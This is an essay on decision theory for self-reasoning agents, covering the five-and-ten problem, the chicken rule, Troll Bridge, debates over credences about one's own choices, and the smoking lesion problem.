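Adding a little uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still err within that 95%. Uncertainty about hardware can be just as misleading. Suppose an agent believes it would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will then expect taking that path to end in disaster, because a damaged agent would do many other things badly. If it always goes left for this reason, it learns nothing about the right-hand path.

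*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) describes a different remedy, proposed by the decision theory researcher Vladimir Nesov. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether its formal system can prove that it won't take some action. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that action. This is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe".

If everything the system proves is true, it can't prove that the agent won't take the 10, because such a proof would make the agent take the 10, so its conclusion would be false. The system can't prove that the agent *will* take the 10 either, because it could then prove that the agent won't take the 5, and the agent would take the 5. For the first action the agent checks, consistency is enough to rule out a proof that the agent won't take it. The system can prove facts about the agent's code, including the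 rule, so if it could prove that the agent won't take that action, it could also prove that the agent will.

The chicken rule blocks the spurious proof. The system can prove from the universe's code alone that taking the 10 pays 10. If it could also prove that taking the 10 pays 0, it could prove that the agent doesn't take the 10, and no such proof exists. The agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs and takes the 10. It never acts on the rule, though the argument depends on the rule being in its code.

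Benson-Tilsen shows that an agent can get the same protection by trying the highest possible payoff first for every action. If its system proved that it won't take the 10, it would also prove that taking the 10 yields the highest possible payoff, and the agent would take the 10. Among agents that know their search order in this way, no other order guarantees the best choice. The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes a similar argument as a danger: an agent reasons that it will never take the 5, that taking the 5 therefore implies any payoff, and that it should take the 5. But an agent whose system proves only truths could not prove the first step, because it would then take the 5 and make that step false.

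Benson-Tilsen calls the chicken rule unappealing because the agent deliberately damages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* discusses one alternative, which is to stop the prover from using the agent's source code. The agent then can't prove that finding P would make it take the 5, so the argument fails at step 4. A commenter objected that this brings back a barrier between the agent and the rest of the world. The barrier does no harm when the choice is between two bills, but an agent that has to recognise copies of itself needs to reason about its own code.

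Ignoring proofs about one's own act is not enough either. In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an earlier version of the same material, Garrabrant gives the agent a twin with the same code and the same two bills. If they take different bills, both get nothing. An agent that ignores proofs that it will take the 5 may still prove that its twin will, and conclude that taking the 10 would earn it nothing. The reader who had suggested ignoring such proofs replied that each agent could have its own tiny chance of acting differently, so that neither could prove what the other would do. Garrabrant had said earlier in the exchange that a true source of randomness would in effect let the agent intervene on its own act.

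A more drastic remedy is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to three assumptions about belief: agents believe what follows from their beliefs, they believe every theorem of their logic, and when they believe something, they believe that they believe it. With self-referring sentences added, these assumptions make the usual logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this, but agents also need rules like those three assumptions for ordinary reasoning.

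The same assumptions limit how far Löb's theorem applies outside mathematics. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) argues that a decision policy will end up endorsing any claim for which it can establish "if I endorsed this claim, it would be correct". This is true if endorsement obeys the same rules as proof. A committee that doesn't endorse everything that follows from its past endorsements can establish this about a claim without ever endorsing the claim itself.

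### Ignorance and control

An agent with the chicken rule can't prove what it will do, so it meets Pereboom's requirement that a deliberator not be certain what she will do. In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky says the feeling of freedom comes from a similar ignorance about which option one will choose, combined with labelling all the options as reachable in one's planning.

*Possibility and Could-ness* describes how a planning program chooses among options labelled in this way. The program works out what would follow if it produced each possible output, then picks the output with the best result. It will actually produce only one of them, and it can't determine which until it has finished. Someone standing on a cliff can truly say "I could jump", meaning that she would reach the bottom if she wanted to. Her jumping may still be physically impossible, because it may be impossible for her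 to want to. This "could" differs from the one in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which means only that a heart attack has some probability.

Both bills are reachable in the five-and-ten agent's search, but the agent works out the wrong result for one of them, so reachability is not enough for a good choice. Yudkowsky's claim about when a program can know its output is plausible for a program that simply runs through its options, but a program that proves things about itself, as this agent does, may learn its output sooner. The chicken rule restores the ignorance of its own output that Yudkowsky expected a program to have while deciding.

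But an agent can be ignorant of its own act without controlling its payoff well. If we changed the agent's last step so that it took the bill with the *lowest* proved payoff, the chicken rule would keep it just as ignorant of its act, and it would take the 5. The original agent controls its payoff well because its act depends on correct information about the bills, and the chicken rule helps by keeping that information correct. If the universe began to pay 20 for taking the 5, the agent would prove this and take the 5.

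A reader of *Decision Theory* thought that an agent that knows it will take the $10 should reason no further. On this view, imagining taking the $5 means imagining a different agent, and the sense of making a decision is a delusion. Nesov replied that an agent doesn't have to do what it has concluded it will do. If it examines its code and concludes that it will take the $5, it can still take the $10. That would be a contradiction, so the situation can't arise, and part of the reason is how the agent would respond.

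Nesov seems to be right that one can write such a program. It would act against its own forecasts, as Bob acted against the predictions of Askell's machine, and this would be no better evidence of free will than Bob's behavior was.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule has a more serious problem, which Demski describes in *Troll Bridge*, crediting the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent that wants to get across a river gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for wading instead. But if the agent crosses the bridge for a dumb reason, a troll will blow it up and the agent gets −10.

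For an agent that relies on proofs in PA, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier version without the troll, in which the payoff for one action depends on whether PA is consistent. Most people who work on these problems think PA is consistent, and if it is, the bridge is safe.

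The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff, so it can handle the five-and-ten problem. Let Q be the statement "If the agent crosses, it gets −10." Suppose PA proves Q but the agent crosses anyway. The agent crosses only if it has also proved that crossing pays more than −10. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, which implies that the agent doesn't cross. But PA can also verify that the agent found the proof of the higher payoff and does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.

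This shows that if Q has a proof, Q is true. The same reasoning works in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves Q. The agent finds the proof and wades through the stream.

It is reasonable for this agent not to cross. By Gödel's theorem it can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its certainty that the bridge would blow up seems unreasonable.

An agent that weighs probabilities ought to do better. If it were 99% sure that its logic is sound, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Demski gives this agent a version of the chicken rule, which makes it take any action that it assigns probability zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and it stays off the bridge in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

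Suppose again that Q has a proof. The agent is certain of whatever its logic proves, so it values crossing at −10 and won't cross to maximize expected utility. It would cross only because of the chicken rule, and then the troll would blow up the bridge. So if Q has a proof, Q is true, and by Löb's theorem Q has a proof. The agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion left it only a millionth of a point worse off, because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion.

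Designers often make learning agents try each action at random now and then, so that the agents learn what each action does. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes this as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that use probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate its own weakness with an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the applicant's code and so can foresee a policy of stealing, but not a random theft. The applicant may therefore learn from random thefts that stealing is profitable, although the interviewer would not hire it if it had a policy of stealing.

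In Troll Bridge, a random trial counts as a dumb reason to cross. According to Demski, an agent that learns in this way may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

### The view from outside the agent

One reader suggested that the agent's reasoning would be correct for an onlooker. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the agent, while deciding, should consider only what its crossing would cause. Demski agreed and said this was the problem he had been describing.

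The two kinds of reasoning differ as reading a barometer differs from setting its needle. The onlooker conditions on the agent's crossing, treating it as evidence about PA. If an engineer carries the agent over the bridge instead, the crossing is no evidence about PA and the bridge holds. By this test the agent's control is imaginary, because it refuses to cross, as though crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent.

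Another reader thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane in plain words: if I cross, I must have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent, so the bridge will blow up. Demski answered with a chess example. A player sees that she can endanger her queen and force checkmate in four moves. But she thinks that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move. She mistakenly treats the move as evidence about her skill before working out whether it is a good move.

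After a long exchange, Demski conceded that a player whose skill varies from day to day may sensibly expect to follow one foolish-looking move with others. But he maintained that this reasoning is circular if the move looks foolish only because she expects to follow it with mistakes. He thought the agent that weighs probabilities reasoned in this circular way, since it had no independent reason to think crossing was foolish.

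Demski has also met defenders of proof-based decision theory who accept that the agent controls whether PA is consistent and therefore consider the problem unfair. Such control is hard to believe in, since the engineer can move the agent across without affecting arithmetic. But they can fairly reply that intervening is easier for the engineer than for the agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that describing a decision problem from outside already divides the world into an agent and everything else. The agent has to find that division itself, and it may have copies that it should treat as part of the same choice.

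Demski's preferred solution is for the agent to learn from experience what its actions lead to, even where logic implies something else. An agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges would still expect 10, whatever it could prove about crossing. A reader worried that such an agent would be ignoring conclusive evidence. Demski replied that some sacrifice of this kind is necessary, because any agent whose expectations always follow logical implication will refuse to cross. The same reader had suggested that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. But the proof is short, and an agent that stopped so early would not have thought enough to be reliable about anything else.

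Taylor argues that policy-dependent source code makes the chicken rule unnecessary. A spurious proof shows that a program, A, takes the 5. But when Taylor's agent considers taking the 10, it supposes that it is running a different program, so a proof about A doesn't determine what the 10 would pay. The agent can therefore know what A does and still evaluate the alternative. This works for the two bills because the payoff for taking a bill doesn't depend on which program takes it.

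The troll's response, however, depends on why the agent crosses. If the agent imagines crossing by adding a special exception to its code, the troll could treat that exception as a dumb reason and blow up the bridge. Taylor accepts that many ways of imagining a different program have this weakness. Even without the chicken rule, the agent has to choose which other program to imagine, and Demski's exception selves are an earlier example of that choice going badly.

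## A person offered bets on her own choice

The chicken rule stopped an agent from proving what it would do. People can rarely prove anything about their next act, but they can often say how likely it is. A woman who has ordered red wine on nine of her last ten visits to a restaurant can reasonably say in the taxi there that she will probably order red. Can she still be 90% confident of that when the waiter is at the table and she is making up her mind?

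Several decision theorists think that a person can't, or at least shouldn't, have a credence about her own choice while she is deliberating. The philosopher Isaac Levi says that deliberation crowds out prediction, and he defends this view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). On this view, a diner has no credence about what she will order from when she starts deliberating until she has decided, although her waiter can have one throughout. Gilboa, who called free will a rational illusion, also holds a version of the thesis. Wolfgang Spohn, who argued for it in 1977, thought that probably anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things one can do as one pleases. Hájek quotes this remark in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* and says that he doesn't find it absurd.

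Spohn's simplest reason is that act credences play no part in making a choice. The woman will order whichever wine she likes best, however likely she thinks she is to order it. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, gives the example of someone in bed who thinks he will probably stay there. If he takes this as a reason to get up, then the more it persuades him, the more likely he is to get up, and the reason disappears. The prediction is no better as a reason to stay, because he can make it false by getting up. White accepts this argument but points out that it covers only the choice a person is making now.

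### A bet on accepting a bet

Another reason concerns how to measure a credence. In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed measuring credences by the bets people are willing to make. He thought we bet throughout our lives, since even going to the station is a bet that a train will run. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price apply this method to a person's present choice.

Suppose a woman can accept or decline gamble A, which pays 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. She values this gamble at 5. To find out how likely she thinks she is to accept A, someone also offers her gamble B, which pays 3 if she accepts A and 1 if she doesn't.

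| What she accepts | What it is worth to her |
|---|---|
| Both A and B | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Only A | 5 |
| Only B | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

She accepts both, which shows only that she prefers 8 to the other three amounts. If B paid 1 for accepting A and 20 for declining it, she would decline A and take B, because 20 is more than 6. That would also show only which amount she prefers. B just adds a bonus to some of her options and isn't really a bet for her, since she decides whether its condition holds.

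B would work as a bet for her brother. If his credence that she will accept A is r, B is worth 3r + 1(1 − r), or 1 + 2r, to him. So if the most he would pay for B is 2.40, his credence is 0.7. The same calculation fails for her because she gets 5 from A alone and 8 from the two together, so she would pay up to 3 for B. The formula then gives her a credence of 1, however unsure she was a moment ago.

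Ramsey seems to have seen this. He wrote that one's own present act is "not an intellectual problem", because one can make it true or false. But he allowed people to have credences about their later acts. Someone starting a diet can wonder whether she will keep it up, though Ramsey thought she could wonder this only by dissociating herself from her future self.

Spohn made a similar point about betting odds. Suppose ordering red is worth 5 to the woman in the restaurant and ordering white is worth 6. She would accept a bet that costs 2 and pays back 4 if she orders red, because red would then be worth 7. But she would refuse a bet at the same odds that costs 0.50 and pays back 1, because red would then be worth only 5.50. Someone betting on another person's order would normally accept both bets or refuse both, depending on his credence, whereas she cares only about the size of the gain.

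Levi uses the figure of 1 to argue for a stronger conclusion, that the woman has no credence about what she will order. She prefers white, so she should be willing to pay up to the full prize for a bet that she will order white. If she had a credence and it equaled her betting rate, she would be certain that she will order white. But Levi holds that an act is an option for her only if she thinks it is a serious possibility, so red would no longer be an option. The rule that she should choose the better wine would then have only one wine to apply to. The same would happen in every choice, so principles of rational choice would never rule anything out.

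He grants that she could coherently have another kind of act credence that played no part in her bets or her expected utility calculations, but he calls such credences "a useless epiphenomenon".

### A bet that changes what it measures

Both arguments from betting assume that a person's credence equals her betting rate. Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that a bet on her own act can change the credence it is supposed to measure. As Herrmann (2023) explains in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, she may think an act unlikely until someone offers to pay her for it. Hájek makes the same point about sleep. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would probably still be awake at 5 a.m. A person can have a credence about her own act even if a bet would change it, just as a thimbleful of hot tea has a temperature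 even though a cold thermometer would cool it.

Rabinowicz also thought that the betting argument would rule out credences about future choices, which Spohn and Levi both allow. If someone offers the woman a large enough prize for ordering red next Tuesday, she will expect to order red then. By Spohn's reasoning, she could have no credence about that choice either.

Levi replied to a different objection from Rabinowicz, that she might refuse to bet on an act because she doubted she would go through with it. He said that if she can doubt this, she is choosing only whether to bet, not whether to act. This fairly describes his example, in which she chooses the wine and the bet together, but it doesn't show what she believed before anyone offered her the bet.

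Levi's step from certainty to a lack of options also has a gap. A woman may be certain that she will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational, just as someone may be certain that she will add up a bill correctly without yet knowing the total. Hájek adds that a rational person needn't be certain that she is rational. And being certain that she won't order red doesn't make her unable to order it, any more than Gilboa's certainty that he won't jump out of his window makes him unable to jump.

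Hájek's main objection is that if people have no credences about their own acts while deliberating, they must lack credences about other things too. Suppose he is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has a credence that she will be worried, he has the same credence that he will go to Iraq. So if he can't have a credence about where he will go while he deliberates, he can't have one about whether she will be worried either. He also finds it natural for credences about acts to change during a long decision. If someone is choosing between two jobs and one university suddenly raises its offer by $10,000, she becomes more likely to accept that offer, and she can surely notice this before she decides.

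In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. They imagine Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and now she is pacing the garden, thinking it over. Reporting that she is 75% confident would be misleading, but she has no new figure yet. An airport arrivals board has a similar gap while its flaps are turning.

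The comparison makes the gap less mysterious but doesn't show that every deliberator has one. If a constable had to decide at once whether to lock up the butler, Miss Marple could probably give him a rough figure. The woman in the restaurant could do the same for a friend choosing a dish to share. She could say "Probably the red, but I'm still deciding," which is an ordinary remark and could help the friend.

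Act credences may also be useful in deliberation. Rabinowicz suggested that people might sensibly spend less time on options they are unlikely to take. In a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, deliberation consists largely of changing act credences. The agent starts with a credence for each option and uses these credences to calculate expected utilities. It then raises its credence in the options whose expected utility is above the average, weighted by its current credences, and repeats this until the credences stop changing.

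### Deciding by coming to believe

The philosopher James Joyce, whose view Liu and Price examine in detail, agrees with Spohn that "I will probably do it" is never a reason to do something. But he thinks that a person's beliefs about her own decisions help cause her acts, and that she can't see herself as free without them.

Joyce separates the act from the decision to do it. To regard ordering white as under her control, the woman must be certain that deciding to order it would cause her to order it, and that deciding not to order it would cause her not to. He calls this condition Efficacy. The woman with the possibly paralysed arm did not meet it for pressing the button, since her credence that her arm would move was only 0.9.

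Joyce then describes deliberation as a gradual change in what a person believes she will decide. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 that she will decide on white. Her credence rises to 0.8 when she remembers that she is having fish, and to 0.95 when she sees that the only reds on the list are heavy. When she becomes certain that she will decide on white, she has decided.

This looks like a strange way to form a belief, because the fish is a reason for drinking white wine, and the best evidence about what she will order is surely that she ordered red on nine of her last ten visits. Joyce replies that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling under the right conditions. As the diner becomes more confident that she will choose white, she becomes more likely to choose it, so her growing confidence is itself evidence that she will.

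He takes this idea from David Velleman, who calls it epistemic freedom. If believing that she will order red would make her order it, and the same is true of white, she may justifiably believe either, because the evidence will support whichever belief she adopts once she adopts it. Jenann Ismael similarly calls choices self-validating "wild cards". She contrasts her view with that of Wittgenstein, who denied that people know their own intentions because it makes no sense for people to doubt their own intentions. Ismael says that people do know their intentions, though this knowledge is of a degenerate kind because it makes itself true.

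Joyce concludes that while someone who regards herself as free is deciding whether to do something, she may ignore any evidence about how likely she is to do it. He calls this the evidential autonomy thesis. It applies only to her present decision, and only if she thinks that decision alone will settle whether she does the act. So the woman may ignore her last ten orders, but she shouldn't ignore a rumour that the restaurant has run out of white wine.

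### Whether to have toast

Liu and Price think Joyce and Levi largely agree. On Ramsey's view, which is close to Levi's, the woman has no belief about her order until she forms an intention, and she then believes that she will order white because she intends to. On Joyce's view, the intention includes a belief. On either view, she doesn't reach her conclusion by studying her past orders, so Joyce and Levi differ mainly in what they call a belief.

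The word "she" is ambiguous too. Suppose she carries a phone that predicts her orders from her past purchases. If "she" includes the phone, she has act credences all the time, which would trivially refute Levi. Defenders of the thesis would say that the phone isn't part of the person who is deciding.

Liu and Price then ask why a deliberator may set aside evidence about herself. The fact that her belief will make itself true is not a sufficient reason. They imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true because it landed face up, but anyone who knows the coin is bent still has evidence about the result before the toss.

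Their explanation is what the philosopher Richard Moran and others call transparency. If someone asks a man whether he believed yesterday that it would rain, he tries to remember. But if someone asks whether he believes it is raining now, he looks out of the window, answering a question about his mind by considering the weather. In the same way, he answers "What are you going to drink?" by considering the drinks.

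In Liu and Price's example, a guest at a bed and breakfast keeps telling the proprietor that he expects to order toast the next morning, but he never orders it. After a week she asks him, somewhat sarcastically, whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to order toast today. The first question makes him think about whether he wants toast. Once he is thinking about that, the second seems only to repeat the first.

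Liu and Price think that the guest would have difficulty even if he could attend to both questions at once. In answering the first, he would be taking responsibility for the answer, and nobody can do that by making a forecast about himself. A simpler explanation would be that he can't think about two things at the same time. Liu and Price compare this possibility to a machine that decides whether to go left or right by unplugging its own processor and tossing it in the air. The machine can't estimate how the toss will come out, because it needs the processor to make estimates.

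This goes further than Joyce, who says only that a deliberator *may* ignore the evidence. On Liu and Price's view, she has stopped asking the kind of question that the evidence could answer. Hieronymi describes a case that counts against the stronger claim. A woman pays neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning she decides to stay on the couch, but she remains confident that they will get her to change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks she might as well go, and goes. She doesn't seem to need to forget about the neuroscientists to make her decision.

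Liu and Price could say that she has only an unused record of an earlier credence, but she is using it if she puts her boots by the door because of it. In a 2015 talk, Price himself had suggested that deliberators may have "muted" act credences, which don't guide the choice in the usual way. Hájek welcomes this as a retreat from the thesis. The idea of muted credences also fits Hieronymi's case, since the woman's prediction can't get her off the couch and the neuroscientists still have to make her decide to walk.

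### The friend at the racetrack

Even if decisions are self-fulfilling beliefs, a self-fulfilling belief is not always a sign of control. An example of White's shows this, although White uses it for a different purpose. A friend has just come into a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees that it would be better to save it or repair his house, but says he is only predicting what he will do, as anyone who knows him would. White thinks the friend is failing to take responsibility for himself, because he speculates about his own conduct when it is his to decide.

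His prediction may well be self-fulfilling. Since he expects to lose the money at the track, he doesn't open a savings account, and he still has the cash on race day. If he had expected to save it, he might have gone to the bank that afternoon. Either belief would come true because he held it, so he has Velleman's epistemic freedom. Yet he hasn't decided anything. The woman in the restaurant became more confident that she would order white as she found reasons to prefer it. He has found good reasons to save the money, but he is as sure as ever that he will gamble it away.

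The friend does have control, because nothing would stop him from banking the money if he decided to. He is like the forecaster who moves the market while believing she only describes it. An insomniac is in the opposite position, because she can't fall asleep by deciding to, even though her beliefs about tonight are just as self-fulfilling as his. If she believes she will lie awake, the worry keeps her awake, and if she believed she would sleep, she would.

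White allows people to make some predictions about themselves. Suppose a woman would like to call her mother on Mother's Day, but she usually ends up saying something cruel on these calls. Suppose also, with invented figures, that a kind call is worth 10, a cruel one −10 and an email 5. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that she will be cruel, calling is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, so she should send the email. This doesn't conflict with Spohn's argument, because she is predicting a later choice, not the one she is making now.

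If she thought a resolution made now would settle how she spoke on the phone, she would value the call at 10 and pick up the receiver. But her control over her later self would be imaginary if she always dropped such resolutions as soon as her mother asked about her love life. She would still be responsible for what she said, because she would be choosing her words at the time.

White limits the use of such predictions. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now to get a laugh. White argues that Pierre can't use his expected disloyalty to justify taking a laugh that a loyal friend would have given up. He could justify telling the secret now if he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do much more harm.

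### Giving the act a probability

Leonard Savage's decision theory, published in 1954 and still foundational in economics, doesn't give an agent credences about her own acts. It divides a problem into states of the world that she can't affect, consequences that she cares about, and acts, which are functions that assign a consequence to each state. She has credences about states, such as whether it will rain, but "I will take the umbrella" isn't a state, so it has no probability.

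Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) argue in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* that Savage's theory is the wrong framework for an agent who regards herself as part of the world. Their richness requirement is that the model include every proposition she can think about, including propositions about herself. Their austerity requirement is that it leave out whatever she considers impossible. Savage's theory fails the first because it gives her no credences about her acts. It fails the second because it requires her to have preferences among all functions from states to consequences. For example, she must rank a function that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't, even if she is sure that no act could do this.

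They prefer a framework that Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It has a single collection of propositions, including "It will rain" and "I will pick up the pen", and each proposition has a probability and a desirability.

Her act credences don't interfere with her choice, because they cancel out. Suppose that a good red is worth 10 to the woman in the restaurant, a good white is worth 8, and a bad wine of either colour is worth nothing. She thinks that 60% of the reds and 80% of the whites are good, and her credence that she will order red is 0.7. To value ordering red, she adds up the value of all the cases in which she orders it, weighted by their probability, which gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 = 4.2. She then divides by the probability of ordering red, which gives 4.2 / 0.7 = 6. For white the result is (0.3 × 0.8 × 8) / 0.3 = 6.4, so she should order white.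 If her credence in red were 0.1, red would still be worth 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. Herrmann admits that this makes the role of act credences in the formula "fairly underwhelming", but it shows that she can assign a probability to an act without treating that probability as a reason for or against the act.

The cancellation fails if she is certain of what she will order. Jeffrey and Bolker's framework assigns no value to propositions with probability zero, so if she is sure that she will order red, she has no value for "I will order white" to compare with the value of ordering red. An agent that has proved what it will do has the same problem. So does the woman in Hieronymi's example, who is certain that she will marry but has not yet decided to, because the framework would assign no value to her refusing. A defender of the framework could say that nobody is ever quite certain of what she will do,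 but would then have to reject Hieronymi's cases.

Levi had already defended Savage against Jeffrey. He said that Savage's division only restricts which propositions have probabilities in a given problem, and isn't a claim about what kinds of things exist. An act in one problem can be a state in another. He also pointed out that a deliberator can manage with conditional probabilities. To choose his holiday, Hájek needs to know how worried his wife would be if he went to Iraq and if he went to Italy, but not how likely he is to go to either.

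That is enough for choosing the holiday, but people make other decisions in the meantime. If Hájek has to decide this morning whether to pay for a visa to Iraq, it matters how likely he is to go. The agents that Demski and Garrabrant describe, which have to reason about themselves as physical systems like any other, would face such questions constantly. Herrmann and colleagues seem to be right about richness, at least for these agents.

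However, putting everything in one collection leaves nothing to mark "I will order red" as something the woman can decide and "it will rain" as something she can't. Herrmann proposes to recover the difference from how her credences change. An agent regards a set of alternatives as under her control if her credences in them track how desirable they are. When the woman learns that she is having fish, white becomes more desirable and she becomes more confident that she will order it. Learning that a friend has planned a picnic makes dry weather more desirable to her, but no more likely in her view.

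The test also allows for partial control. Herrmann applies it to a marathon runner from the debate between Hájek and Katia Vavova, who argues that deliberation at least complicates prediction. The runner has evidence that he might give up even if he decides to run. As running the marathon becomes more desirable, he becomes more confident that he will do it, but never fully confident. White's friend would fail the test. If his bank offered to double whatever he deposited, he would agree that saving had become even better but still expect to lose the money at the track.

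Herrmann's test concerns whether an agent takes herself to be in control, so she can pass it without having that control. Joyce says that deciding by coming to believe would be mere wishful thinking if the beliefs were not self-fulfilling. Suppose another man at the track grows more confident in his horse the more he stakes on it. His credences track what he wants, so by Herrmann's test he takes himself to control the race, even though his stake has no effect on how fast the horse runs.

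## A smoker who may carry a harmful lesion

A man who thinks that his stake makes his horse run faster can find out that he is wrong by watching a few races. He would be slower to notice if something else led him to stake more and also made the horse more likely to win. In 1959, the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the idea that smoking and lung cancer go together because a gene might incline people to smoke and also make them prone to cancer. Smoking does cause cancer, but philosophers have kept Fisher's hypothesis as a thought experiment called the smoking lesion. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* calls a version of it "Big Tobacco's Dream".

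*Decisions are not about changing the world* takes its version of the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get this cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. A woman is deciding whether to smoke. She values smoking at 1,000 and avoiding cancer at 1,000,000, and she can't detect the lesion or do anything about it. Suppose also that half of all people smoke, and that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion.

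If she conditions on smoking, her credence that she has the lesion is 0.8. Her chance of cancer is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794, which leaves a 20.6% chance of avoiding it. Smoking is therefore worth 206,000 + 1,000 = 207,000. If she conditions on abstaining, her chance of avoiding cancer is 79.4%, so abstaining is worth 794,000.

Now suppose someone decides by coin toss who will smoke. Half of each group will have the lesion and half will get cancer, so intervention gives a different answer.

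| | Smoking | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| By conditioning | 207,000 | 794,000 |
| By intervention | 501,000 | 500,000 |

Causal decision theorists use the second row and conclude that she should smoke, because smoking makes her 1,000 better off whether or not she has the lesion. Evidential decision theorists use the first row and conclude that she should abstain. They need only think that abstaining would be good news, not that it prevents cancer. If she abstains because she thinks it will protect her, her control over the cancer is imaginary, like the picnicker's control over the weather.

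*Decisions are not about changing the world* argues that it makes no difference to the smoker whether smoking causes cancer or a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, since she can't cure the lesion. But it would make a difference to a government thinking of banning cigarettes, because a ban would save lives only if smoking caused cancer.

### Smoking, and intervening to smoke

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists is about whether an intervention occurs when someone decides, rather than about what makes a choice rational. Causal decision theorists think that one does, and evidential decision theorists disagree. Both can agree to choose the option that makes good outcomes most likely, given that one chooses it, but one can condition either on smoking or on an action that brings the smoking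 about. In a passage that Stern quotes in *Decision and Intervention*, Glymour and Meek locate the disagreement in "the causal processes at work in the context of decision making".

An intervention to smoke is a cause of smoking that is not an effect of the lesion. The causal Markov condition, a basic rule of causal modelling, implies that two things are independent if neither causes the other and they have no common cause, as long as we haven't learned about something they both affect. The intervention and the lesion meet these conditions. So if the woman learns that she has intervened to smoke, she learns nothing about whether she has the lesion, and conditioning on the intervention gives the figures in the second row of the table.

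She may not be sure whether her choice is an intervention. Let q be her credence that it is independent of the lesion, and suppose that her choice is no evidence about this, so that q is the same whichever option she takes. She then values her options as follows:

- Smoking is worth 501,000q + 207,000(1 − q).
- Abstaining is worth 500,000q + 794,000(1 − q).

Smoking is better if 1,000q is greater than 587,000(1 − q), which means that q must be greater than 587/588, or about 0.998.

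| q | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207,000 | 794,000 |
| 0.5 | 354,000 | 647,000 |
| 0.9 | 471,600 | 529,400 |
| 0.99 | 498,060 | 502,940 |
| 0.999 | 500,706 | 500,294 |
| 1 | 501,000 | 500,000 |

So even if she is 99% sure that her choice is independent of the lesion, she should abstain. The threshold is high because she gains only 1,000 by smoking if she is right, but smoking is worth 587,000 less than abstaining if she is wrong. If she valued smoking at 100,000, q would only have to exceed 0.83.

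The assumption that her choice is no evidence about q matters little here. Without it, she has one credence in her independence given that she smokes and another given that she abstains, and she should smoke only if their average exceeds 0.998.

The belief that q measures is her belief that her decision is her own, at least in the sense that the lesion has no part in it. This is a belief about what affects her, not about whether smoking affects cancer, which she knows it doesn't.

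### Who needs q

A causal decision theorist can do without this belief. Only someone who values acts by conditioning on them needs to know whether her choice is independent of the lesion. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, recommends an older method from David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. The agent values each option separately under each hypothesis about the facts she can't affect, then averages the results using her present credences in those hypotheses, without revising those credences to fit the option she is considering. Smoking is 1,000 better whether or not she has the lesion, so it is 1,000 better on average, whatever q is.

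But leaving such beliefs out sometimes seems wrong. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment discusses a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. A man who is certain that determinism is true can raise his arm or keep it down, and his payoff depends on whether the past and the laws of nature determine that he keeps it down.

| | They determine that he keeps it down | They don't |
|---|---|---|
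| He raises his arm | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| He keeps it down | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Under standard causal decision theory, he should raise his arm, because he can't affect the past or the laws and raising it pays $9 more in each column. But he knows he will lose $1 if he raises it and win $1 if he doesn't. Kment agrees with Ahmed that the agent should keep his arm down.

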